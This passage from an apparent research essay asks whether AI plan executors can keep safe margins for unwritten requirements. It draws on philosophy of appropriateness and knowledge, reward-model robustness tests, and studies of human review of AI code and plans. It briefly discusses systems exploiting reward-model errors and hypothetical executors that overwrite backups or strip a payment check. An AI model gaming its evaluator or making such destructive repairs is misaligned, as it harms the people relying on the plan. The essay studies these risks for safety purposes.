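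The approximation is also far easier to compute. With equal weight on cost and disruption, it solved 893 of 1,847 benchmark problems, compared with 123 for the exact method. Most of the plans it found were no less disruptive than ordinary lowest-cost plans, but some problems involved a trade-off. In one satellite problem, the exact method reduced the number of changed facts from 8 to 3 while raising the cost from 9 to 12.

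These measures don't require anyone to anticipate a particular side effect, because a model usually records many more facts than the goal mentions, and the measures discourage changes to all of them. Pozanco and colleagues argue that minimizing changes works better than forbidding them, since people often can't tell in advance which facts a plan could leave alone. This approach suits unwritten properties that the model can already express, such as keeping the old patient database until staff have checked the new one.

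Turner and colleagues found that even randomly generated extra goals led agents in small simulated worlds to avoid side effects. The hope is that an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many different goals will also preserve things that matter for goals nobody thought of. This can protect a variable the model leaves out if damaging it usually also changes something the model includes. Many things are connected in this way, so a general preference for small changes probably prevents some accidents.

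The connection fails for the backup drive. Installing a new disk increases the plan's disruption because it adds a fact to the clinic's model, "a new disk is present", while overwriting the backups changes no recorded fact. A penalty on disruption would therefore make the backup drive look even better compared with the new disk.

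## Appropriateness and whether it could have a margin

Appropriateness is a plan's fitness for its setting, as judged by people who know that setting. Whether a 3 a.m. text message is acceptable is a question of appropriateness, so a better model would not settle it. Without an agreed condition for appropriateness, there is no obvious boundary from which to measure a margin.

### What makes a plan appropriate

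Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, describe appropriateness as a guide to conduct that communities create for themselves. They give it five features:

- It depends on the situation, on people's roles and on their culture.
- It is arbitrary, in the sense that a community could have settled on a different standard.
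- People usually follow it automatically.
- It can change quickly.
- People enforce it by showing approval and disapproval.

Some of these standards are explicit norms, which people can state as rules. Others are implicit norms, such as how close to stand in conversation, which nobody can state precisely even though people agree about particular cases. The clinic's unwritten standard for late-night messages is an implicit norm.

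Appropriate conduct isn't always good conduct. Leibo and colleagues point out that behaviour people now find abhorrent was considered appropriate in societies with slavery. An executor that keeps a plan appropriate is therefore following a community's standards, whether or not they are good.

Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, applies a similar idea to information. On this account, sharing information respects privacy if it suits the context and follows that context's norms of distribution. In an example from Zimmer (2005), *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, a doctor may tell other doctors a patient's symptoms to help with a diagnosis, but may not give the patient's name. Nissenbaum (2007) notes that the confidentiality rules of medicine and law already work this way.

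The theory describes a flow of information by its subject, sender, recipient, content and the terms on which it passes. Changing any one of these can reverse the judgment. Suppose the clinic's reviewer approves a plan to text a patient at 15:00 with the words "Your appointment is tomorrow at 9:00". Three small changes would each probably make the plan unacceptable:

| What changes | New version |
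|---|---|
| Recipient | The same text goes to the patient's employer |
| Time | The text goes out at 03:00 |
| Wording | "Your fertility appointment is tomorrow at 9:00", on a phone that relatives can see |

Each change replaces one action, so each has a plan distance of 2, and the wording differs by one word. Further facts can reverse these judgments again. For example, the employer may be an acceptable recipient if the patient asked the clinic to confirm the absence.

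### Dependence without continuity

Most philosophers accept that moral facts supervene on other facts, which means that two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) notes that philosophers who disagree about the nature of morality typically agree on this. The same seems true of appropriateness. If two plans and their settings are identical in every respect, including what people there think, one can't be appropriate and the other inappropriate.

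Supervenience provides no margin, because it requires some difference behind every change of judgment but sets no minimum size for that difference. Leibo and colleagues mention a bloody religious conflict over a difference as small as whether to make the sign of the cross with two fingers or three.

A sudden change of judgment doesn't rule out a margin either. The clinic's deadline turns from met to missed at exactly 06:00, and the original plan still had 90 minutes to spare. The margin is the plan's distance from the nearest change of judgment, which can depend on which detail of the plan changes. If the clinic's patients accept texts until 21:00, the 15:00 text could go out up to six hours late. But changing one digit of the phone number could send it to a stranger, and no smaller change to the number is possible, so the executor has no usable margin in the recipient.

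The boundary of what is appropriate can also move while the plan stays the same. In an experiment that Leibo and colleagues cite, a whole group adopted a minority's convention once the minority made up about 25 percent of it. A margin for appropriateness could shrink without anyone announcing it, unlike a deadline margin, which stays valid until someone changes the deadline.

### Reasons that change sides

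The philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues that a feature can count in favour of an act in one case and against it in another, a view called holism about reasons. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the fact that a remark would be funny may be a reason to make it, a reason not to, or no reason at all. Dancy uses holism to support moral particularism, the view that moral thought doesn't depend on principles.

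Holism makes trouble for a margin because it prevents anyone from giving each feature a fixed weight. Consider whether the clinic should name a drug in a text message:

| Message | Names the drug | Leaves the drug out |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent warning to stop taking it | Appropriate | Inappropriate, because the patient won't know what to stop |
| Routine reminder to collect it | Inappropriate, because others may see the screen | Appropriate |

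Suppose a message's score starts at c, with a added if the message names the drug and b added if it is urgent. Either a or b can be negative, and a message counts as appropriate if its score is zero or more. The two appropriate messages score a + b + c and c, and the two inappropriate ones score a + c and b + c. Both pairs add up to a + b + 2c. That sum would have to be at least zero for the appropriate pair and below zero for the inappropriate pair, so no choice of a, b and c works.

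An extra term for messages that are both urgent and specific would fix this example. But every new feature might interact with the others in the same way. Twenty yes-or-no features have more than a million combinations, and if holism is true, a few extra terms may not be enough.

Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, replies that the reasons in Dancy's examples are not ultimate. On this view, naming the drug matters only because of what it leads to. The more basic reasons, "the patient learns what they need to know" and "nobody else learns it", may count the same way in all four messages. Crisp adds that some principles are hard to see as anything but constant, for example that causing an animal to suffer always counts against an act.

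If Crisp is right, a score could behave more steadily if it used these deeper reasons. The clinic would then have to predict who will see the patient's screen, which is harder than checking whether a message contains a drug's name. It would also have to decide how much each reason matters, even if each one always counts in the same direction. Holism is therefore a strong objection to scores built on surface features, but a much weaker one to scores in general.

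### Concepts with no descriptive pattern

John McDowell's argument concerns concepts such as "courageous" and "selfish", which both describe and evaluate. Some philosophers hold that people can split such a concept into a description and an attitude, so that an outsider could learn to apply the description without sharing or understanding the attitude. Croom's *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein’s Rule-Following Considerations* explains how McDowell uses Wittgenstein's discussion of rule-following to reject this view. On McDowell's view, someone who doesn't grasp the point of calling acts courageous couldn't work out from the acts' other similarities which new ones count as courageous.

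The resulting claim, which philosophers call the shapelessness thesis, is that no non-evaluative similarity unites the things an evaluative word covers. Acts that the clinic's reviewers call considerate might include staying silent at night, waking someone at 3 a.m. and delaying bad news until a relative arrives. Supervenience still guarantees that some non-evaluative description covers exactly the considerate acts. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that description could be an enormous list of alternatives full of irrelevant detail, which explains nothing.

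Even if the thesis is true, individual plans can have margins. Suppose outages of 1 to 2, 5 to 6 and 9 to 10 hours are acceptable, for unrelated reasons. An outage of 5.5 hours is still half an hour from the nearest unacceptable one. Shapelessness does make the boundary hard to find, because nobody can extend a simple pattern from known cases to new ones.

Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, accepts that the phenomenon needs explaining but argues that general factors that aren't specific to evaluation can explain it. If that is right, "considerate" poses the same sort of difficulty as many ordinary descriptive words. There would then be one less reason to think evaluation is uniquely hard to measure, but the clinic would still have no boundary from which to measure a margin.

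### A margin from what the reviewer knows

The philosopher Timothy Williamson's margin-for-error principle suggests a way to get a margin without describing the boundary. Under this principle, someone knows something only if it would also be true in sufficiently similar cases. So if a reviewer *knows* that a plan is appropriate, every plan the reviewer could easily have mistaken for it must be appropriate too.

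Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, defends the principle with two premises, which apply to a reviewer as follows:

1. **Knowledge has to be safe.** A reviewer who knows that a plan is appropriate could not easily have held the same belief wrongly about a very similar plan. In Srinivasan's example, a prankster has fixed a screen showing rain outside a window. Someone who looks out while it happens to be raining believes truly that it is raining but doesn't know it, because they would have believed the same a moment after the rain stopped.
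2. **People judge similar cases alike.** Someone who sees a jar of 1,000 marbles and thinks it holds a lot will be disposed to think the same about a jar of 999. Likewise, a reviewer who believes that one plan is appropriate will be disposed to believe it of a very similar plan.

Suppose one of these very similar plans is inappropriate. The reviewer could easily have believed it appropriate (second premise), so the reviewer doesn't know that the original is appropriate (first premise). Therefore, if the reviewer does know that the original is appropriate, all the very similar plans are appropriate too.

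Williamson (2013), in *Very Improbable Knowing*, puts a number on this with an unmarked clock seen from a distance. Let h be the width of the margin that the viewer needs in order to know something about the time. If h is 5 minutes and the hand points to 4:00, the viewer can know that the time is between 3:55 and 4:05, and nothing more precise. A viewer who knows that the time is before some limit must therefore be looking at a hand more than 5 minutes short of it. For a reviewer, the corresponding result is:

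if the reviewer knows that a plan is appropriate, its margin for appropriateness is at least h

This is a real margin for an unwritten property. But without such a margin, a reviewer can't reliably tell whether a plan is acceptable. In the hospital example, the 4-hour outage was only six minutes inside the unwritten limit. A reviewer whose sense of that limit was accurate to about 15 minutes could not have known that 4 hours was acceptable, so their approval would have been correct partly by luck.

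### Discrimination and plan distance

The quantity h depends on how finely the reviewer can judge, so it can differ greatly from plan distance. Suppose a reviewer reads a plan fairly quickly:

| Change to the plan | Plan distance | Could the reviewer easily confuse the two versions? |
|---|---|---|
| One digit of a patient's phone number | 2 | Yes |
| Cloud storage instead of the local disk | 2 | No |
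| New names for 20 temporary files, each written by its own action | 40 | Yes |

If the reviewer knows that the original plan is appropriate, the versions with the new digit and the new file names must both be appropriate too. The principle implies nothing about the cloud version, which the reviewer would have recognised and refused. Yet an executor most needs guidance about changes like that one.

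The version with the wrong digit is inappropriate because it sends medical details to a stranger. So a reviewer who only glanced at the number did not know that the original plan was appropriate. Checking the number against the patient's file would fix this by making the reviewer's judgment finer, which reduces h. Careful reviewing therefore makes it easier to know that the original plan is appropriate, but shrinks the margin that follows from knowing it.

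The reviewer must do more than notice that two plans differ. Srinivasan remarks that someone can hear that French and German are different without being able to tell which is which. Similarly, a reviewer can easily see that one reminder goes out at 21:14 and another at 21:15, but may not reliably know which minute is the last acceptable one.

Srinivasan describes a person who wakes up cold and warms so slowly that no moment feels different from the one before. The same reasoning applies to a reminder that could be sent at any minute from 20:00, which is acceptable, to 03:00, which isn't. If the reviewer knew each acceptable time to be acceptable, the principle would make the next minute acceptable too, and after 420 steps 03:00 would be acceptable. So there must be acceptable plans near the boundary that this reviewer can't know are acceptable. A series of repairs can cross that boundary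 even if the reviewer would struggle to judge any repair differently from the one before.

Reviewers may also be unable to tell whether they have the knowledge that the margin depends on. In the clock example with one position per minute and h equal to 5, a viewer at 4:00 knows that the time is between 3:55 and 4:05. At 4:01 the viewer would know only that it is between 3:56 and 4:06, so they couldn't rule out 4:06. The viewer therefore knows "between 3:55 and 4:05" only when the time is exactly 4:00, which is one of the 11 times they can't rule out. If all 11 are equally likely, the probability on the viewer's evidence that they know it is 1/(2h + 1), or about 9 percent.

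The looser claim "between 3:50 and 4:10" does better, because the viewer would know it at all 11 times. In this example, a plan needs about twice the minimum margin before the reviewer can be sure it has any.

### Whether approval requires knowledge

Philosophers still dispute the margin-for-error principle. In *Luminous Margins* (2004), Weatherson argues that Williamson uses the wrong form of the safety requirement. Srinivasan agrees that safety alone doesn't produce the principle, which is why the second premise is needed. Selim Berker asks whether a person might stop believing that they feel cold at the very moment they stop feeling cold, in which case they would never be wrong and would need no margin. Srinivasan answers that this timing isn't enough, because in some very similar situation the person would have gone on believing they felt cold a little longer.

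Berker's objection is harder to dismiss if believing something helps make it true, as may be the case with appropriateness. Leibo and colleagues hold that conduct is inappropriate because people treat it as inappropriate. If so, a whole community could hardly be mistaken about its own standard, though a single reviewer could be, since no individual sets the standard alone. For cases where belief and fact are linked by definition, Srinivasan relies on a stricter requirement, under which a person also lacks knowledge if they would be almost as confident in a similar case where the belief was false.

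Other critics accept the principle for rough observation but deny that it covers all knowledge. Cohen (2023) argues in *The Uncoordinated Teachers Puzzle* that it describes what people learn from an inexact look at something. *Inexact Knowledge and Dynamic Introspection* gives an example in which a clock shows 12:17 and a truthful source says that the time is not between 12:00 and 12:16. The listener then knows that it isn't 12:16, although 12:16 is only a minute away. Similarly, a reviewer could know from a reliable colleague that a certain specialist is allowed to see a patient's results, even if no other doctor is.

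Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, finds a further exception where the relevant quantity has the same value in all close cases. Suppose the clinic keeps each patient's number in a locked record, and every plan copies it from there. No close case involves a neighbouring number, so a reviewer could know that the recipient is right without a margin for error. If the clinic let its executor edit that record, some close cases would again involve neighbouring numbers.

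The principle is still disputed. Fiat (2025) reports in *Knowing to infinity* that Goldstein denies it in a recent account, while Fiat defends a view of knowledge that keeps it.

In practice, reviewers may approve a plan without knowing whether it is appropriate. They approve plans because the benefits seem to outweigh the risks, because they trust the planner, or because they have the authority to give permission. The engineer on the Hyatt Regency project approved drawings without reviewing the connection that failed. None of these approvals implies that the plan is appropriate, let alone that it has a margin of h.

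Williamson extends the clock argument to rational belief, but only by stipulating that the viewer clearly has no reason to suspect an illusion. In general, a rational belief can be false, so a reviewer can reasonably approve a plan that is unsuitable. De Rizzo (2025), in *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs*, argues that the margin-for-error argument doesn't carry over straightforwardly from knowledge to belief. Reviewers may therefore be able to report what they believe about a plan, even if they can't report whether they know it.

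### Scores from learned evaluators

Developers already train AI systems to express human judgments as numbers. A reward model, for example, scores how good a response to a request is. The clinic could train a similar model on its reviewers' past decisions and use it to score every repair.

Leibo and colleagues give some reason to expect this to work. They argue that language models absorb many common-sense constraints from human writing. Their example is a cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone. This once looked like a hard design problem, but a language model can handle it without special rules. They also say that such systems don't fail through indifference to side effects, which looks too optimistic given the office tests described earlier.

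Even a good score doesn't establish a margin, because the distance to the nearest failing plan also depends on how quickly the score can fall. Suppose the evaluator gives a plan 0.9 and the pass mark is 0.5. If the score falls by at most 0.01 for each unit of plan distance, the plan can change by 40 units and still pass. If it can fall by 0.2 per unit, the plan is guaranteed to pass only within 2 units, the distance produced by replacing a single action. The score is 0.9 in both cases, so someone has to establish the rate separately.

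In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested how steady such scores are. They took an existing benchmark that pairs a better and a worse response to each request, and altered the text in 28 ways that should leave the better response ahead, such as paraphrasing, adding typos, putting spaces around punctuation or renaming the variables in a program. They then measured how often each of ten leading reward models still preferred the better response, which guessing would do 50 percent of the time.

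The alterations substantially reduced accuracy for models of every type and size, and some pushed it below 50 percent. In the mathematics problems, the correct answers had always appeared in one format and the wrong answers in another. Swapping the formats could reduce a model's accuracy from more than 95 percent to 73 percent. Some alterations hardly affected the rankings but drastically changed the scores, which would matter to a clinic that relied on a fixed pass mark.

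These models are now old, so the figures shouldn't be taken as error rates for current evaluators. Some of the alterations were also imperfect. Wu and colleagues checked only a small number of the machine-written paraphrases by hand. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which applies the same test to further reward models, notes that the more natural alterations may not fully preserve meaning.

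Still, the result exposes a basic obstacle, which is that nobody can derive a margin for a plan from a score that depends partly on how someone phrased it. Two descriptions of the same plan are at distance zero on any metric that compares what the plans do, so an evaluator that scores them differently breaks the transfer condition, just as a score that separates the external-drive and cloud plans does.

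Training can reduce this problem. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model with an added penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. The table gives its accuracy in percent next to that of a model with standard training:

| Type of request | Standard, original text | Standard, altered text | With penalty, original text | With penalty, altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
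| Harder chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

The penalty made the model steadier in every category, even under kinds of alteration it had not seen in training. But it also made the model less accurate on the original text in every category, and on the altered text for safety requests. Wu and colleagues point out that a perfectly robust evaluator can be useless. One that gave every plan a score of 1 would be unaffected by any alteration, but it would also approve the cloud repair.

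An evaluator's score should also hold steady under some edits and change under others, even when the edits are equally small. Rephrasing step 2 of the clinic's plan shouldn't change the score if the action stays the same, but adding the word "fertility" to a patient's text message should change it a lot. Both edits alter only a few words. reWordBench covers the first kind of edit, and Wu and colleagues describe tests of sensitivity to changes in meaning as a separate line of work.

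If developers solved all of this, they would have a margin for the property "the evaluator accepts this plan", which is a written property because the evaluator and its pass mark define it exactly. To show that the margin also covers appropriateness, someone would have to show that people who know the clinic would accept every plan that the evaluator accepts within that distance.

Checking a random sample of plans would not be enough, because executors don't choose repairs at random. Wu and colleagues warn that systems trained against a reward model exploit its mistakes. They did find that steadier scoring helps. When they generated 64 responses to each request and kept the highest-scoring one, the steadier reward model's choices beat the standard model's more often than they lost. But another language model judged those comparisons, and it had also written the paraphrases for training.

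## How much of plan approval rests on unwritten judgment

The more often unwritten properties decide whether a reviewer approves a plan, the greater the risk an executor takes by checking only the written ones. No study appears to have measured how often they do. Researchers have measured related things, mostly in software development, and their results range from a few percent to about three quarters, largely because they counted different things.

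### Choosing what to count

Counting the unwritten properties doesn't work, because the list has no end and anyone can divide a property further. For example, "patient data stays in the clinic" could count as one property or as one for every patient.

Almost every reviewer assumes that a plan won't set fire to the building, so close to 100 percent of approvals depend on at least one unwritten property, and counting them is uninformative. It is more useful to count the approvals that depended on one named property, such as keeping data in the clinic, but this requires asking reviewers about plans that lack it.

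The easiest way to measure how much approval rests on unwritten judgment is to count the plans that passed every formal check but were still refused by the reviewer. This count misses the unwritten properties that a reviewer wanted and the plans already had, because a reviewer refuses a plan only when it lacks something they want.

Suppose the clinic's reviewer would never let patient data leave the building and has no other unwritten requirements. Two planning systems each produce 200 plans that pass every written check:

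| Planning system | Plans that send data out | Refusal rate | Approvals that depended on keeping data in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | 0% | 200 of 200 |
| Careless | 30 | 15% | 170 of 170 |

The reviewer applies the same standard to both. The refusal rate therefore depends on the planner as well as the reviewer, and a rate of zero doesn't mean that approval rests on written properties alone. The refusal rate is also a poor guide to repairs, because an executor with a full disk may try things that the original planner never proposed.

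Refusals can also make unwritten judgment seem more important than it is. A reviewer may refuse a plan because it violates a written property that the formal check tested badly. Reviewers are also inconsistent and may refuse a plan they would have approved the day before.

### Code changes that passed their tests

In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study that comes close to counting such refusals. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source software projects. For each problem, an AI agent writes a change to the project's code, and automated tests check whether the change works. In a real project, maintainers decide which changes go into the code. The tests correspond to the formal check and the maintainers to the reviewers, although maintainers review a finished change rather than a plan for one.

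METR recruited four maintainers from three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest), which account for 95 of the 500 problems. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, on the website where they normally review code. METR told them that the changes had passed automated tests, but not who had written each one. When they refused a change, they gave their main reason.

To see how consistent the maintainers were, METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only about 68 percent of these. METR therefore treats 68 percent as the maximum score, so an acceptance rate of 34 percent becomes 50 percent after adjustment.

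On average, the models' success rate was 34.9 percentage points lower according to maintainers than according to the tests. After the adjustment, the gap was 24.2 points. Across projects, it ranged from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest.

These are shares of all the problems, including those where the change failed the tests, so the share of passing changes that maintainers refused is higher. The models passed the tests on about 56 percent of the problems, and subtracting the 34.9-point gap leaves about 21 percent. Maintainers therefore refused a little over 60 percent of the changes that had passed. With the adjusted gap, the share is about 43 percent, which METR describes as roughly half.

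The tests seldom rejected valid changes. Maintainers also looked at 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid change for only one problem.

The adjustment is uncertain because it is based on 47 changes. With a sample of this size, the maintainers' true acceptance rate for such changes could be 54 percent or 80 percent. The adjusted gap would be about 17 points at the lower rate and about 30 at the higher. METR's published error figures do not include this uncertainty.

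### Separating missed failures from judgments of quality

Not all these refusals rest on unwritten properties. METR's categories help to separate them, if the problem report that the agent was trying to resolve counts as part of the specification:

| Main reason for refusal | What it covers | Was the property unwritten? |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality | The change has bugs or doesn't solve the problem | Usually not, because the report asked for a solution |
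| Breaks other code | The change damages something unrelated | Often, although a better test could detect it |
| Code quality | The code is verbose or doesn't follow the project's standards | Partly, because projects write some of their standards down |
| Other | Maintainers recorded no specific reason | Unknown |

Refusals over core functionality resemble the case of the Hyatt Regency walkways, which failed to meet a written requirement. Better tests would reduce these refusals even if no one learned more about what maintainers want.

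The highest estimate of the unwritten share, which treats the tests as the whole specification and counts every refusal, is a little over 60 percent of the changes that passed, or about 43 percent after the adjustment. The lowest estimate counts only refusals for poor quality that no written standard covers. It is above zero, since maintainers refused changes for verbose code and similar faults. But METR's quality category combines breaches of written standards with matters of judgment, so the lowest estimate can't be calculated from it.

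Two other results suggest that quality judgments matter. Maintainers accepted changes from Claude 4 Opus only slightly more often than those from the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures were less serious, because it passed tests that the older model had failed and maintainers refused the changes only for their quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models, although the same maintainers judged them all. As with the clinic's two planning systems, the number of refusals depended on which system had produced the work.

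Maintainers also estimated how close each change was to being acceptable, as a percentage. Counting every change rated above 80 percent as a success reduces the unadjusted gap from 34.9 to 23.8 points. So about a third of the gap came from changes that needed only finishing touches, and the rest from changes that needed more work.

Maintainers rated the human-written changes 90 percent complete on average, yet refused about a third of them. METR takes this as a sign that the last part of a review is subjective. But the projects' standards may have risen since the original decisions, and the maintainers lacked their usual automatic checks, which could also explain the refusals. Whatever the cause, an executor that perfectly predicted one maintainer's decisions could still be wrong about another's.

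The study covers one benchmark and three projects. The agents had one attempt at each problem, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. METR therefore doesn't present the result as a limit on what AI can do, and expects better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. The newest of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, so these refusal rates may be too high for current models. A lower rate would mean that newer models meet more of the maintainers' unwritten standards, not that maintainers rely on them less.

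### What code reviewers have commented on

Older studies examined reviewers' comments rather than their decisions. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) analysed nine reviews at a software company and 23 by students, all of code that developers had already tested. About 75 percent of the 759 issues that reviewers reported did not affect what the software visibly did. Most of these made the code harder to understand or change, for example through unclear names or badly organised functions. With false alarms excluded, such problems made up 77 percent of the issues at the company and 85 percent of those from students.

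*Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* reports a similar ratio of 75 to 25 for more than 1,400 changes that reviews led to in two projects.

The three-quarters figure does not measure how much of approval is unwritten, because a reviewer can point out a bad variable name and still approve the code, and some of the issues broke written rules. The company had a 90-item checklist, and nearly half the items concerned how easy the code was to understand and change. But reviewers rarely used the list, and some employees didn't know it existed, so those employees were in practice applying an unwritten standard.

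Comments also reflect what is easy to notice. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, sorted 570 review comments at Microsoft and found that 29 percent suggested improvements to working code and only 14 percent concerned defects. Yet 44 percent of the 873 programmers they surveyed gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing. Some interviewees complained that reviewers concentrate on formatting because it is easy, and miss real mistakes. The second most common type of comment was about understanding what a change did and why. A reviewer still working that out may approve a plan without noticing a property they would have insisted on.

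### Requirements that the approver did not know about

Reviewers can't refuse a plan over a requirement they have never thought of. Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (October 2026), examined how often such requirements emerge during work with AI coding agents. In 56 percent of 100 random conversations from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between users and agents, the user's first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary.

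Annotators then looked at the useful requirements that users added later in those sessions. They judged that an agent could have inferred 52 percent of them before the user mentioned them. The agent's evidence included errors and results that appeared during the work, so the 52 percent does not measure what someone could have inferred at the start. The annotators also knew what each user had gone on to ask for, which can make a requirement look more obvious than it was.

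The 56 percent suggests that an agent's written instructions often omit some of what the work needs, but it is a share of instructions, so it doesn't measure how often approvals rest on unwritten properties. The remaining 48 percent of the later requirements also matter, because an agent couldn't reasonably have inferred them from the session so far and someone had to supply them.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. According to the shop's logs, when a payment times out, the customer has usually been charged already and only the confirmation is missing, so a retry would charge them twice. The owner hasn't seen this, so their instruction doesn't say that each order must be charged exactly once.

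Consider two plans that the owner might receive for approval:

| Plan after a timeout | Would the owner approve it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Send the payment again | Yes | Many customers pay twice |
| Check whether the payment went through, then send it again only if it didn't | Yes | Each customer pays once |

Neither case would appear in a count of refusals. If the plan simply sends the payment again, "each order is charged once" is not a tacit approved property, because the plan never had it, and the owner approved a bad plan. If the plan includes the check, the property qualifies, provided that the counterfactual test allows for consequences a competent person could have worked out from the logs. Under that test, the owner would have refused a version without the check.

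Suppose the check starts to fail and the executor repairs the plan by removing it. Asking the owner whether the check matters may not help, because the owner may see it as an unnecessary delay. To find out, the executor has to read the logs or get the owner to read them.

### Whether writing a plan brings out hidden requirements

Liu and colleagues also built a test called TiGanEval, with 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks. Each task has five requirements that software can check. The initial instruction covers at most two of them, and in 39 percent of the tasks it covers none. The agent can discover the rest from files, records or experiments. After seeing the agent's work, a simulated user reports problems, such as a customer having paid twice.

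The eight leading models in the test had first-attempt success rates 53 to 67 percentage points lower with partial instructions than with full ones. MiMo-v2.6-Pro, for example, met all five requirements in 81.3 percent of tasks with full instructions and in 28.1 percent with partial ones. After four attempts with feedback from the simulated user, it reached 62.5 percent. The size of these drops depends on how many requirements the designers left out, so it does not show how often real instructions fail.

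Having to write a plan might make an agent look for missing requirements before it acts. Liu and colleagues tested this with a plan mode, in which the agent first designs a plan and then carries it out. They compared it with working directly from the partial instruction:

| Model | All requirements met, direct | All requirements met, with a plan | Average share met, direct | Average share met, with a plan |
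|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 3.1% | 3.1% | 41.6% | 45.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 21.9% | 17.2% | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 25.0% | 21.9% | 66.3% | 55.0% |

Planning didn't raise the rate of complete success for any of the three models, and two of them met fewer requirements when they planned. The agents often stopped exploring too early, wrote plans that covered only part of the task, and then carried out those plans.

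A plan can look complete to a reviewer because its author never found the requirement it fails to meet. In the payment case, a reviewer who read "send the payment again after a timeout" would have no reason to suspect a double charge without looking at the logs. No human reviewed the plans in this test, so the result doesn't measure what a reviewer would have caught.

### What people notice in an agent's plan

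Many agents now offer people a plan to review before starting work, partly because users have had little control over the plan. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) reports that users couldn't influence the quality of an agent's plan after their first request and often felt stuck with poor results. It recommends letting them review and edit plans before the agent acts.

Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, tested such a feature at Microsoft. They asked 24 people to work with an AI agent on spreadsheet tasks such as making a household budget or choosing a holiday from a large table of destinations. Each person did one task with a plan mode and a similar one without it. In plan mode, the agent asked clarifying questions and then presented a plan of up to seven one-sentence steps. It changed nothing in the spreadsheet until the person told it to go ahead.

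Kumar and colleagues recorded when each person first mentioned each requirement:

| When the requirement first came up | With plan mode | Without plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Without any prompting | 46% | 64% |
| In answer to the agent's question | 37% | 1% |
| After seeing the plan | 7% | No plan |
| After seeing the agent's changes to the spreadsheet | 10% | 35% |

Only 10 of the 24 people changed the first plan they saw, and only two edited it directly. People stated about 156 new requirements in plan mode, or 6.5 each. Roughly 11 of these came up when they saw the plan and 16 after the agent had acted on it, so people discovered more requirements from the results than from the plans they had approved.

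One explanation is that the agent's questions had already brought out most of what people wanted, which left little for the plan to reveal. The plans may also have been too brief to reveal much, since the agent was told to leave out technical details. Or people may not have read them closely. The study can't separate these explanations. Under any of them, approving a plan without changes doesn't mean that someone has considered everything that matters to them.

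The tasks were also small and personal. Participants had about 15 minutes, could undo anything they disliked, and were nearly all new to this kind of spreadsheet agent. A reviewer accountable for a hospital's records might read a plan more carefully. But the participants were planning their own budgets and holidays, so they knew their preferences better than most reviewers know an organisation's.

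### Splitting judgment into a rule and a remainder

Psychologists can estimate how much of a person's judgment a simple rule can capture. Their method comes from Egon Brunswik's lens model, which describes how people use observable cues to judge something they can't observe directly. For instance, an employer may predict a candidate's success from test scores and years of experience.

Researchers collect many cases and record the cues, the person's judgment and the actual outcome. They then calculate two weighted sums of the cues, one that best predicts the outcomes and one that best reproduces the person's judgments. The lens model equation relates the person's accuracy to these sums:

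r_a = G · R_e · R_s + C · √(1 − R_e²) · √(1 − R_s²)

Each symbol is a correlation, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no linear relation:

| Symbol | What it correlates |
|---|---|
| r_a | Judgments and outcomes, which gives the person's accuracy |
| R_e | Outcomes and the weighted sum that best predicts them |
| R_s | Judgments and the weighted sum that best reproduces them |
| G | The two weighted sums |
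| C | The parts of the outcomes and of the judgments that the weighted sums don't explain |

The term with G is the accuracy that the weighted sums capture, and the term with C is the remainder. C is positive if the person tends to be right in ways that the weighted sums miss. They may be using information that nobody recorded, but a positive C doesn't prove this, because they may also be combining recorded cues in a more complicated way, like a clinic that names the drug in urgent messages but not in routine ones.

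*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined results from 78 papers covering 259 sets of judgments. Accuracy averaged 0.55, G 0.81, R_e 0.79, R_s 0.80 and C 0.05. The published version (2008) covers 249 sets from 86 papers.

Putting these averages into the equation gives an approximate split:

0.81 × 0.79 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.61 × 0.60 ≈ 0.51 + 0.02

So the remainder supplies only about 3 percent of the accuracy. The same calculation gives different results for different groups:

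| Group | C | Accuracy captured by the weighted sums | Remainder | Remainder as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.01 | 2% |
| Experts | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 13% |
| People given the cues | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 2% |
| People who had to work out the cues | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 8% |

Plan reviewers are usually closer to the experts and to the people who had to work out the cues for themselves. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that the second group was using information the researchers had left out of their models.

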